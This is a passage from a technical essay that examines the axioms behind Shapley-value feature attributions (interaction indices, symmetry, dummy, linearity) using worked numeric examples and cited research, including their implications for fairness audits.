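- Dummy: a feature that adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount, and every larger group that contains it gets 0.
- Symmetry: relabelling the features only relabels the scores.
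- Efficiency: the scores of all groups with up to k members sum to v(all) − v(none).
- Interaction distribution: in a game that pays out only when all members of T are present, smaller groups within T get 0 if they have fewer than k members.

At order 1, the index is the Shapley value. At order 2, a single feature gets v({i}) − v(none), its contribution when nothing else is known. A pair gets the average of Δᵢⱼ over all orderings of the features, evaluated each time at the set of features that precede both i and j. The AND model now gets 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair, so all the output depends on the combination. The OR model gets 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair, so either feature is enough and the second is redundant. The averaging model gets 1/2 for each feature and 0 for the pair.

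Shapley values can be recovered from these scores. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, prove that adding half of each of a feature's pair terms to its own score gives its Shapley value. For AND this is 0 + 1/2 = 1/2, and for OR it is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. A reader who wants one score per feature can still have it, and can see how much of it comes from the pair terms.

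Dhamdhere and colleagues also tried the index on trained models. In a film review promising that fans of whodunits "won't be disappointed", an interaction that captures the negation accounted for 78% of the change in the sentiment score. In a model of house prices, most of the influential pairs behaved like OR, with a pair term opposite in sign to the two single scores. The researchers think this is because the features are correlated.

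### A new choice of axioms

The first four axioms in that list look like natural extensions of Shapley's, but they do not single out one index. Take a game whose value is 1 if three particular players are all present and 0 otherwise. If only single players get scores, symmetry and efficiency give each of the three 1/3. At order 2, the three pairs get scores too. If each player scores a and each pair scores b, efficiency requires only that 3a + 3b = 1. Interaction distribution fixes the scores by setting a to 0. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) makes the related point that efficiency still holds if one averages the Shapley-Taylor scores over the orders with unequal weights.

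In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) find the interaction distribution axiom unnatural because it makes the scores of smaller groups depend only on what those groups do by themselves, and assigns everything else to the largest groups scored. They illustrate the problem with a team of 11 people. One person alone earns nothing. In larger teams, each member brings in 1, but each pair costs the team 0.2 through poor cooperation. A team of five therefore earns 5 − 2 = 3, while the full team earns 11 − 11 = 0. At order 2, the Shapley-Taylor index gives 0 to every person and every pair, even though smaller teams such as the team of five earn money.

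Faith-Shap replaces the interaction distribution axiom with faithfulness, which requires the scores of all the groups inside a coalition to add up to roughly that coalition's value. More exactly, the scores must minimise a weighted sum of squared errors over all coalitions. Tsai and colleagues prove that only one index does this and also satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. At order 1, it is again the Shapley value. In the team game, it gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191. These scores add up to about 2.84 for a team of five, but they also imply that one person working alone earns 0.95, when the true figure is 0.

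The two indices thus disagree about what a single score should mean. In the Shapley-Taylor index, it is what the feature does alone. In Faith-Shap, it is the feature's part in the best overall approximation. Three small games show how far apart the results can be:

| Game | Shapley value | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | Faith-Shap, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three players needed | 1/3 each | Players 0, pairs 1/3 | Players −1/6, pairs 1/2 |
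| Any two of three needed | 1/3 each | Players 0, pairs 1/3 | Players 1/3, pairs 0 |
| Beetle | Temperature 2/3, mutations 1/6 | All causes 0; temperature with a mutation 2/3; both mutations −1/3 | All causes 1/6; temperature with a mutation 1/2; both mutations −1/2 |

In the beetle game, both indices show that the mutations are redundant and that each works together with the temperature. However, the Shapley-Taylor scores are identical in the first two rows, so the AND/OR problem recurs at the level of pairs. Faith-Shap distinguishes those two games, but it gives negative scores to players who never lower the value of any coalition. It also assigns zero interaction to every pair in the majority vote, which Dhamdhere and colleagues regard as a pure case of interaction.

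Order 3 would remove these problems, since the scores from both indices would then be the dividends. With more features the problem would return at a higher order, because a linear rule that produces fewer scores than there are dividends must give some different games the same scores.

Researchers have not settled on one index for groups of features. *Coopetitive Index* (2025) adds two more, one of which is the only index that satisfies its own set of four axioms. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) examines a lung-cancer risk model with n-Shapley values, another extension with a uniqueness claim. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) derives formulas for several competing indices. Uniqueness is therefore a weaker argument for groups than for single features, because each index is unique under its own axioms.

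The kinds of term are also a choice. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) treats each dividend as the strength of an AND relationship. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) also uses OR terms, which are added when at least one member of the group is present. The OR model can then be described exactly by a single OR term of 1, instead of the three numbers 1, 1 and −1, which are also exact. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) describes OR interactions as a special kind of AND interaction, so the benefit of using OR terms is a shorter description.

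### Many more numbers

An order-2 explanation has 55 scores for 10 features and 465 for 30. A text of 1,000 words would have 499,500 scores for pairs alone. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) describe the orders as a scale from the Shapley value to the full set of dividends. The full set reproduces the value of every coalition, but they consider it difficult to interpret because the number of terms doubles with each added feature. Dhamdhere and colleagues accept the same trade-off for their index, which loses less information at higher orders but gives a longer explanation.

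Computing the scores also takes many model runs, though the number varies between indices. On 15-word film reviews, Tsai and colleagues needed 887 runs to estimate the top-order Faith-Shap scores to a given accuracy, and 2,781 for the Shapley-Taylor scores.

Most of the interaction terms may not matter. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that the vast majority of interactions in the language models it studied are close to 0. *SPEX* (2025) uses this sparsity to search for the important interactions among more than 1,000 features without listing every group of features. *ProxySPEX* (2025) cuts the number of model runs by a factor of ten by also using the observation that when several words interact in a language model, smaller sets of those words often interact too. SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse, and even when they are, working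 through the results by hand can be slow, according to the SPEX paper.

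## Symmetry: whether features with equal roles deserve equal scores

Efficiency alone would allow scores of 0.9 and 0.1 in the AND and OR models. The equal split comes from symmetry.

### What symmetry compares

Symmetry compares features only through their marginal contributions. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes it as a form of anonymity, because players who are interchangeable in this sense must be treated identically, whoever they are. An input's size, its place in a causal chain and its meaning to people matter only if they change v, as with the number of seats in the parliament example. Symmetry doesn't require features with different contributions to get different scores, so a rule that gave every feature the same share of the total would satisfy it.

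Game theorists questioned the symmetry axiom long before anyone applied it to machine learning. In *On weighted Shapley values*, Kalai and Samet (1987) point out that it assumes the players are alike in every respect that the game leaves out. They consider two players who earn 1 together and nothing alone. The Shapley value gives each a half, even if the project needs far more effort from one, or if one represents many people and the other only a few. They think equal treatment could be unjustified when the players are parties or cities, and suggest weighting each player by the number of people it represents. These reasons don't apply directly to features, but a similar problem arises when a dataset describes one characteristic in a single column and another in ten.

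Van Batenburg shows that the version of symmetry implied by Lundberg and Lee's supplement contradicts their other axioms. Suppose one feature is present in the input, another is absent, and the model responds to both in the same way. Missingness gives the absent feature a score of zero, and symmetry then gives the present one the same score, so neither accounts for the prediction. The standard axioms avoid this conflict because the dummy axiom gives zero only to a feature that never changes v.

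### Multiplying independent features

Kumar and colleagues describe a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of 0. The average of a product of independent features is the product of their averages, so the expected output is 0 if any feature is unknown. Every coalition is therefore worth 0 except the full one, which is worth f(x), and each feature gets f(x)/d. With two features whose values are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5.

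The scores don't reflect how strongly each input affects the output or how unusual its value is. Raising the first input by 1 increases the output from 1 to 1.1, while raising the second by 1 increases it to 11. If both features usually lie between −2 and 2, the first value is also very unusual and the second is close to average.

Symmetry and efficiency are enough to force all d features to share f(x) equally, though Kumar and colleagues blame the additivity axiom for this result. The game is the unanimity game on all d features, multiplied by f(x), and Sarpong and Commey need only these two axioms to divide such a game among its members. Any two features are interchangeable because a coalition that lacks either one is worth 0, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and efficiency makes all the scores sum to f(x).

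To show what could happen without additivity, Kumar and colleagues propose an alternative rule that gives zero to dummy features and divides the total equally among all the others. For the product, this rule also gives every feature f(x)/d.

A defender of SHAP could reply that the equal scores are correct but narrow, because they measure only how far knowing a feature moves the expected output. Knowing only that the first input is 10 doesn't move it. Averaging removes the difference between the inputs before symmetry applies. Suppose instead that both features average 1. The expected output is then 1 with neither known, 10 with only the first known, 0.1 with only the second known, and 1 with both known. The features are no longer interchangeable, and their scores are 4.95 and −4.95. So the complaint about equal scores is at least partly about the value function v.

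### Recording the same feature twice

Duplicated features cause a different problem. In the loan example, a second record of the debt raised income's score only from 0.3 to 0.33, but the effect can be much larger. Let A and B be independent features that are 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the model output their product. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and A and B score 1/2 each. Now add a column C that always equals B, and use a conditional value function, under which knowing C also reveals B.

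A and either B or its duplicate, C, are now enough to determine the output. A therefore contributes 1 unless it comes first, so its score is 2/3. B contributes 1 only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B, so they get 1/6 each. A's score is now four times B's, although the model gives the same output as before for every case that can occur in the data. With nine identical records of B, A would get 0.9 and the nine records would share 0.1.

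Duplicating one feature can also lower the other's score. The copy of B makes A come first less often, which helps A only because a product gives more credit to features that come late. Suppose instead that a model raises an alarm if it detects at least one of two rare, independent warning signs. When both signs are present, each scores about 1/2. If the data record one of them twice, the other's score drops to about 1/3, and the two records together get about 2/3.

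The copy need not be exact. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, work out the scores for a product when a third feature is merely correlated with one of the two that the model multiplies. For signs, their formula gives these results:

| Features in the game | A | B | C | B and C together |
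|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| C agrees with B in 80% of cases | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C always agrees with B | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

This matters most if B is a protected attribute, such as sex, and C is a proxy that reveals it, such as the title Mr or Ms. An auditor who includes only A and B finds that sex accounts for half of the prediction. An auditor who also includes the title finds that sex accounts for a sixth and that A is far more important. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model can differ in this way. A company could lower the score for sex by adding proxies to the data, without changing any decisions.

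An interventional value function would not settle the matter. If the model uses B and not C, C gets zero, and B and sex keep 1/2 each. But if the model uses C instead, sex gets zero, even though every decision stays the same.

Related features can also distort the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit. Miroshnikov and colleagues note that US lenders must send rejected applicants a notice explaining what contributed to the decision. When many features depend on one another, the scores spread a meaningful contribution thinly across them, so informative features fall in the ranking and less useful independent ones rise. A lender that reported only the top few features might leave out the main reason because ten features share its score.

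In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) present evidence that ordinary choices about data can have large effects on feature importance. They used US census data from Virginia to train models that predict income and public health insurance. When they grouped ages into ranges and retrained the income model, the importance rank of age moved by as much as 20 places for some people. In another experiment, they left the model alone and changed only the data given to the SHAP software. Putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race in the insurance model close to zero, while 98% of the explanations still matched the model's original prediction.

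Hwang and colleagues merged categories rather than copying columns, so their experiments do not test duplication directly. Merging also removes information, so some change in the feature's score is reasonable. But a routine decision about how to record race could determine whether an audit raises any concern about race.

### Equal treatment as the neutral choice

Defenders of symmetry can argue that equal treatment is neutral when there is no reason to rank one feature above another. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, call symmetry "a reasonable initial expectation" because it puts all features on an equal footing, and they describe the average over every order of the features as "maximally data-agnostic". Without the axiom, scores could depend on arbitrary choices such as column order, as in the fixed-order rule that gave x₃ nearly all the credit for a product.

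Anyone who gives up symmetry must also decide which feature orderings to favour. Asymmetric Shapley values use causal knowledge to restrict these orderings, but according to a review summary from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, it was unclear when causes should come before effects and when effects should come first.

This defence is persuasive once the list of features is settled, but the choice of list affects the scores. In the example with A, B and C, either B or C comes before A in two thirds of the orders. Keeping only B and giving the order "B, then A" a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2 produces the same result. Kalai and Samet prove this more generally for groups in which any one member has the same effect as the whole group. The total Shapley value of such a group equals what it would get as a single player under a rule that weights each player by the number of members it represents.

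Treating the three columns equally therefore favours B, the characteristic stored twice. Someone who deliberately favours B gets the same totals as someone who stores it twice, but only the first has openly given up symmetry. The second may not have noticed making a choice. One-hot encoding, a common way to prepare data, can create such duplicates by turning each category into its own yes/no column. Hwang and colleagues give the example of smoking, which becomes one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker". The two columns carry identical information, and an explanation may give both a high score.

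An applicant or an auditor usually wants to know about income or sex, regardless of how many columns record it. It is still consistent to hold that the scores are about columns, and that 2/3 is the right score for A in a table with three columns.

### Grouping related features

One remedy is to divide the features into groups of related columns and compute Shapley values with each group as a single player, as Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) do in *groupShapley*. If B and C form a group, the group and A each score 1/2, and adding more copies of B to the group doesn't change either score. All four axioms still hold, but symmetry now applies to groups rather than individual features. Grouping also shortens the calculation. With 50 features in five groups, the formula for each score has 16 terms instead of about 560 trillion.

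A common shortcut is to add up the single scores afterwards, as Hwang and colleagues do for the columns that record race, but this can give a different answer. In the example, B and C would get a combined score of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of functions, one for each group. In the example, A is independent of B and C, but the model multiplies instead of adding.

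The Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, also gives scores to single features. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes it as a two-step procedure. The groups first play a game among themselves, and the members of each group then divide its payoff in an internal game, with the Shapley value deciding the shares both times. This is the same as averaging over only the orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. In the example, that rules out B, A, C and C, A, B. A comes last in two of the four remaining orders, so it gets 1/2, while B and C get 1/4 each. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that a group's total under the Owen value always equals its score as a single player, which is not true of the ordinary Shapley value.

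The SHAP software's documentation describes PartitionExplainer, a tool that computes Owen values from a hierarchy of groups. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* introduces another tool, which lets users specify the hierarchy themselves.

The Owen value satisfies symmetry within each group and between groups, but not always between features in different groups. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features that each average 0, and someone groups the second and third. All three are interchangeable in v, yet the first gets 1/2 of the total and the others get 1/4 each. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the grouping makes sense.

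Jullum and colleagues say there is "no gold standard" for grouping. They suggest grouping features by meaning, such as all the facts about a house's location, or by statistical dependence, and they think comparing several groupings can be informative. The method in *Shapley Sets* finds groups from the game itself, by grouping features whose effects cannot be separated. For the product of A and B, it would put all three columns in one group with a score of 1, which doesn't show their relative importance.

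Grouping features can also hide what an auditor is looking for. A bank could put sex in a group called "personal details" with age and occupation, and report only the group's score. Even if the bank uses a more sensible group, made up of sex and its proxy, the auditor learns from a score of 1/2 how much information about sex contributes to the prediction, but not which of the two columns the model reads. To find that out, the auditor would have to run the model on cases where the columns disagree, and if the proxy is exact, the data contain no such cases.

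## Dummy: what it means for a feature to play no part

If a model reads a person's title and ignores the column for sex, the dummy axiom may seem to settle what sex should score, since a feature that plays no part gets zero. But playing no part can mean three different things:

- The feature adds nothing to any coalition in the game.
- The feature never affects the model's output, whatever values the other features have.
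- The feature makes no difference to this prediction, because changing it alone would leave the output the same.

The dummy axiom applies only to features that add nothing to any coalition. People who read an explanation usually want to know whether a feature plays a part in the model or in the prediction, and a feature can play no part in one of these three senses but still play a part in the others. Someone choosing inputs for a new model may mean that a feature plays no part if the best available model would do just as well without it.

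### A copied coin

Suppose a model outputs the result of a fair coin toss, x₁, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The data also contain a copy of x₁, called x₂, which the model does not use, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The coin lands heads, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1.

| Features known | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
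| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Scores for x₁ and x₂ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |

In the conditional game, the copy x₂ reveals the toss as well as x₁ does. Whichever column comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds 0, so each scores 1/4. The model never uses x₂, but x₂ adds 1/2 to the empty coalition, so the dummy axiom doesn't require its score to be 0. In the interventional game, fixing x₂ leaves x₁ random, so x₂ adds nothing and scores 0.

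A feature the model uses can also be a dummy in the conditional game. If the model outputs x₁ − x₂ instead, the output is 0 for every case in the data, so every coalition is worth 0. Both columns are therefore dummies and score 0. Their interventional scores are 1/2 and −1/2.

### A fault or the detection of a proxy

Merrick and Taly consider it a fault to give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. In a second version of their moving-company example, the model hires every man and no women, regardless of lifting ability. For a man who lifts well, the conditional scores are 0.05 for sex and 0.05 for lifting. Lifting gets credit because every good lifter in the data is a man, so lifting well reveals that an applicant is a man. Merrick and Taly object that these scores hide the model's bias, because a reader would conclude that it uses both features equally. The interventional scores are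 0.10 for sex and 0 for lifting.

Sundararajan and Najmi worry that a conditional score could convince an auditor that a model responds to a sensitive feature, even when the developer has made sure that it doesn't. Their linear model of diabetes progression uses only three of its ten features, but the conditional game also gives nonzero scores to the other seven. Such scores can be large. In one constructed example, the model outputs y², and its output for a rare case with x = 5 and y = 5 is 22.5 above the average. Either value alone identifies the case, so x gets half the difference, 11.25, though the model doesn't use x.

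Others want an audit to detect this kind of influence. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, start from redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used zip codes, which largely reveal race in segregated areas. An audit of what the model reads would find no use of race. Adler and colleagues instead alter the other columns just enough that they no longer predict race, and measure how much accuracy the model loses. In the coin example, this would mean scrambling x₁ until it no longer revealed x₂. A model that had always predicted the toss correctly would then be right only half the time, so the unread copy would count as highly influential.

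Their method doesn't use Shapley values, and it measures accuracy over a whole dataset instead of explaining one prediction. But Kumar and colleagues point out that conditional value functions fit the same principle, because they give weight to a feature that helps predict the features the model uses. On this view, the score of 1/4 for x₂ is a successful detection.

The disagreement is mostly about whether to ask which columns the model reads or what information reaches its output. A conditional score cannot show which columns the model reads, because the coins would also get 1/4 each if the model read only x₂ or averaged the two. The score also does not distinguish a worrying proxy from a harmless correlation. If race influences a model based on zip codes because the two are correlated, then lifting ability influences a model that hires by sex for the same reason.

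An auditor can learn more by computing both kinds of score. A conditional score of 1/4 and an interventional score of 0 suggest that the model ignores x₂ but responds to something associated with it. But the software may not provide the conditional score. Kumar and colleagues note that TreeSHAP estimates conditional averages from the trees themselves, which contain no information about features outside the model, so it isn't designed to give weight to an unused proxy. The auditor's inference also assumes that the model ignores any feature with an interventional score of 0, which the dummy axiom does not imply.

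### The missing converse

The converse of the dummy axiom is false, because a feature can score zero and still change v. Suppose that v(none) = 0, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 2 and v(1, 2) = 1. Feature 1 adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes after feature 2, so it scores 0. Feature 2 adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after feature 1, so it scores 1. Feature 1 changes the value of every coalition it can join, yet it gets the same score as a feature that does nothing. The model x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂ produces this game when both features are 1 and the baseline is (0, 0).

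In an early and influential defence of the method, *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) overlook the possibility that a feature can influence the prediction and still get a score of 0. They explain the axiom by saying that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a score of 0. They then conclude that, thanks to the axioms, "any effect the features might have on the classifiers output will be reflected" in the scores. Users rely on this conclusion when they read zero as "no influence", but it requires the converse of the axiom, that a feature with a score of 0 has no influence.

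Štrumbelj and Kononenko were trying to correct a failure of earlier methods, which changed one feature at a time. In the expression "1 OR 1", changing either value alone makes no difference, so those methods treat both values as irrelevant, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko call an incorrect explanation. When both values are unknown, the expression equals 1 in three quarters of cases, so their method splits the remaining quarter equally and gives each value 1/8. Considering every coalition solves the problem with OR, but averaging over the coalitions allows positive and negative contributions to cancel.

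Their conclusion is easier to defend if it refers to all the scores together. In the cancellation game, feature 2 would score 2 if feature 1 were not a player, and it scores 1 when feature 1 joins. Feature 1's effect therefore appears in feature 2's score, and someone who sees only feature 1's score of 0 can't know this. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, cite the 2010 wording as evidence of a widespread belief that Shapley values measure actual influence. Their own test of irrelevance, however, is a logical one, under which a feature is irrelevant if it occurs in no minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction.

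Misleading zeros also occur in ordinary models. Kumar and colleagues show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. An applicant with exactly the average income therefore gets 0 for income, however heavily the model relies on it. Income is a dummy in this applicant's game because gains relative to poorer people have already cancelled losses relative to richer ones in the calculation of v.

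The admissions model g + d − 2gd is more troubling. In department 1, it admits every man and rejects every woman. If gender and department are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, gender's score is g(1 − d). This is 0 for every applicant to department 1, so an auditor who checked all of them would see only zeros for gender.

Checking a feature's score on more cases helps only if they are the right cases, because a feature can matter even if its interventional score is 0 for every case that can occur. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show this in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. In their example, the data lie on a ring in the plane, and the model's output clearly varies with feature 1 along the ring. The interventional game also evaluates the model off the ring, where the researchers chose outputs that make feature 1 score 0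 at every point on the ring.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a converse over a larger set of cases, which includes every combination of values that the features can take separately, even combinations that never occur together. A feature scores 0 throughout this set if and only if the model's output doesn't depend on it anywhere in the set. They write the score as the difference between two weighted averages of v, one over coalitions with the feature and one over coalitions without it. The average without the feature cannot vary with the feature's value. If the score is always 0, the two averages are always equal, so the average with the feature cannot vary with its value either. They prove that this happens only if the model's output doesn't depend on the feature.

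In the admissions model, gender would score 2 and −2 for applicants to the other department, revealing its effect. For real data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend shuffling each column separately before computing the scores, to produce the extra combinations. This test is cautious, since a feature can fail it even if it affects the outputs only for impossible cases. The test also requires scores from many cases, so it does not help a reader who has a single explanation with a zero in it.

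### Adding the converse as an axiom

No rule can satisfy the original four axioms and also give a nonzero score to every feature that changes the value of some coalition. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the four axioms, and it gives such a feature a score of zero in the cancellation game.

Giving up symmetry wouldn't help. Suppose a linear rule gives feature 1 all of its own dividend and a share p of its joint dividend with feature 2. If feature 1's own dividend is p and the joint dividend is −1, feature 1 scores p − p = 0 for any p. Yet it adds p if it comes first and p − 1 if it comes second, and these cannot both be zero.

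A rule could average the absolute values of the marginal contributions, so that only a true dummy would score 0. But in the cancellation game, each feature would score 1, for a total of 2, while v(all) is 1, so the rule violates efficiency. It also violates linearity.

In a monotone game, adding a player never lowers the value, so no marginal contribution is negative and contributions cannot cancel. The Shapley value gives every marginal contribution a positive weight, so a player's average is zero only if all its contributions are zero. The converse of Dummy therefore holds in these games without a new axiom.

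Database researchers treat the facts in a database as players and use Shapley values to measure how responsible each fact is for a query's answer. For a yes-or-no query, a coalition's value v is 1 if its facts make the answer yes, and 0 otherwise. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) describes the usual dummy axiom as "desirable but insufficient", because a score should also let people decide whether a fact is relevant. The stronger version requires a score of zero for irrelevant facts and a positive score for all others. According to *Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2024), the Shapley value meets this requirement for every monotone yes-or-no query, such as whether any recipe contains fish.

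When a query contains a "not", a fact can affect the answer and still have a Shapley value of 0. Reshef, Kimelfeld and Livshits (2019), in *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value in Conjunctive Queries*, describe a query that asks whether the database lists any pair in one order but not in the reverse order. If the database contains (1, 2) and (2, 1), either fact alone makes the answer yes, but both together make it no. Each fact therefore contributes 1 when added first and −1 when added second, which average to 0.

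A score of zero means that a player has no effect if that player's contributions never have opposite signs, even when the game as a whole is not monotone. Reshef and colleagues give the example of a query about farmers who export a product to a country where it does not grow. Adding a fact about who is a farmer can only change the answer from no to yes, and adding a fact about what grows where can only change it from yes to no. A fact of either kind that scores zero thus has no effect on the answer.

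If a higher income never lowers a credit model's output, whether income's contributions can cancel depends on v. They cannot cancel when v uses a single reference person, because they are all positive or zero for an applicant who earns more than that person, and all negative or zero for one who earns less. When v averages over many people, gains and losses can still cancel, as they do for the applicant with an average income.

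Even where an exact score of 0 shows that a feature plays no part, an estimated score of 0 may not. In a 21-player construction by Reshef and colleagues, one player changes the answer only if ten particular players come before it and the other ten come after. Its score is 10! × 10! / 21!, or about one in 3.9 million, so an estimate based on a few thousand random orders would almost certainly be 0.

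In *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2026) propose changing the game instead of the axioms. One of their queries is true if any recipe contains both meat and wine, or contains fish but no wine. The first recipe in the database contains fish, meat and wine, so it satisfies the query. The second contains fish and wine but no meat, so it does not. In the usual game, the wine in the first recipe scores 0 because its positive and negative effects cancel, while the wine in the second gets a negative score.

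In one of their replacement games, v counts the minimal sets of facts that support the answer, given everything else in the database, and that lie within the coalition. This count never falls as facts join. The meat and wine in the first recipe now get 1/2 each, and all the other facts get 0. These zeros show which facts play no part in supporting the actual answer, but the scores no longer measure how the answer would change if some facts were missing.

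## Linearity: whether scores should respect sums of models

Linearity relates the scores in one game to the scores in others, whereas efficiency, symmetry and dummy each apply to one game at a time. Whether linearity is a reasonable requirement for explanations therefore depends on what it means to add two games.

### What it means to add two games

The sum of two games v and w gives each coalition S the value v(S) + w(S). If v and w come from models f and g with the same features, case and data, their sum is the game for a model that outputs f + g. This is true of both interventional and conditional value functions.

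Sums of models are common in practice. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, use linearity to explain ensembles. A bagged ensemble averages its members' outputs and a boosted ensemble adds them up, so a feature's score for the ensemble is the average or sum of its scores for the members.

Linearity does not help with ensembles that combine their members in ways other than a weighted sum. Suppose two of three decision trees approve anyone with a high income, and the third approves anyone with low debts. An applicant has both, and the reference case has neither. If the ensemble outputs the share of trees in favour, income scores 2/3 and debt 1/3, which are the averages of the scores in the three trees. If it outputs the majority decision, it always follows income, so income scores 1 and debt scores 0. Linearity does not connect these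 scores to those of the trees, because a majority decision is not a weighted sum of votes.

Linearity also applies to sums that don't correspond to any ensemble. The uniqueness proof splits the loan game into an income game, a debt game and a joint game, but these don't come from three separately trained models. However, the proof doesn't need linearity for all games. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that for a given game v, it is enough to apply the axioms to sums and differences of v's subgames, in which only some of the players count. In the loan example, subtracting the income-only and debt-only subgames from the gains over 0.4 leaves the joint game. With a single reference case, each subgame comes from the same model with some features frozen at their reference values. A defender of SHAP therefore needs linearity only for parts of one model, but still has to explain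 why the score for the whole should be the sum of the scores for the parts.

Game theorists have doubted this axiom since the 1950s. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected that people may not play a combined game as they would play its two parts separately, so its value to them need not be the sum of the two values. Kumar and colleagues quote Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's 1994 textbook, which calls additivity "mathematically convenient". They also credit that book with the remark that additivity is "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, though game theorists usually attribute the remark to Luce and Raiffa. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) describes additivity as a desirable technical property that is arguably less appealing as a principle than the other axioms.

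Luce and Raiffa's reason does not apply to features, because features don't bargain and cannot change their behaviour when someone averages two models. Any argument against linearity in explanations has to be based on how linearity affects the scores.

### Sharing equally instead

Dropping additivity would make room for other rules, such as the equal split among non-dummy features that Kumar and colleagues propose. In their formula, each dummy keeps its own value, v(i), and the other features share the rest. With D for the set of all features and U for the set of dummies, they print the share of each feature outside U as:

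ψ(i) = (1 / |U|) × [ v(D) − the sum of v(j) over all j in U ]

The divisor looks like a mistake. It is |U|, the number of dummies, but it should be |D| − |U|, the number of features that share the rest. We can check this with a linear credit model that has four independent features. For one applicant, income adds 0.30 to every coalition, debt adds 0.15, years in work add 0.05, and the postcode adds nothing.

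| Feature | Shapley value | Rival rule as printed | Rival rule, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| Debt | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| Years in work | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The printed version assigns three times the available total, and it would divide by zero in a model without dummy features. The corrected version satisfies efficiency, symmetry and dummy, but it is useless for a linear model. It gives income and years in work the same score, although income adds six times as much. Kumar and colleagues conclude that additivity seems necessary for scores to be meaningful in an additive model.

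That conclusion depends on how one defines a dummy. Kumar and colleagues define it as a feature that adds nothing to any coalition, and the table uses this definition. Under Endriss's broader definition, a dummy may add the same amount v(i) to every coalition. All four features are then dummies, so the rival rule gives each its own value, which matches the Shapley value without additivity. The broader dummy axiom is therefore enough to get sensible scores for linear models with independent features.

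Kumar and colleagues also argue that if people use the scores to judge which changes in the data would move the prediction most, Shapley values are as uninformative for non-additive models as the rival rule is for linear ones. Their example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of 0. Every feature in this model gets the same score as the others, whatever their values.

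The claim is true of that product but not of all non-additive models. The loan model is also non-additive, and its expected score would fall by 0.4 if income became unknown again and by 0.3 if debt did. The Shapley scores of 0.3 and 0.2 understate both effects but rank them correctly, whereas the rival rule gives each feature 0.25.

### Log-odds or probabilities

Linearity has a further consequence for models that output probabilities. Many classifiers first compute log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no", and then convert the result to a probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and higher log-odds always mean a higher probability. A lender therefore approves the same people whether it requires log-odds above 0 or a probability above 0.5.

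The scores can nevertheless rank the features differently on the two scales. Consider a model with three features and a single reference case, which supplies the values of the unknown features:

| Features known | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 2 and 3 | 5.5 | 0.996 |
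| All | 6 | 0.998 |

With three features, a feature's contribution has a weight of 1/3 if it joins first, 1/6 if it joins second, after a particular feature, and 1/3 if it joins last. In the sums below, the second term is feature 1's contribution after feature 2, or feature 2's after feature 1, and the third term is the contribution after feature 3.

Log-odds:

φ(1) = 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83

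φ(2) = 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.08

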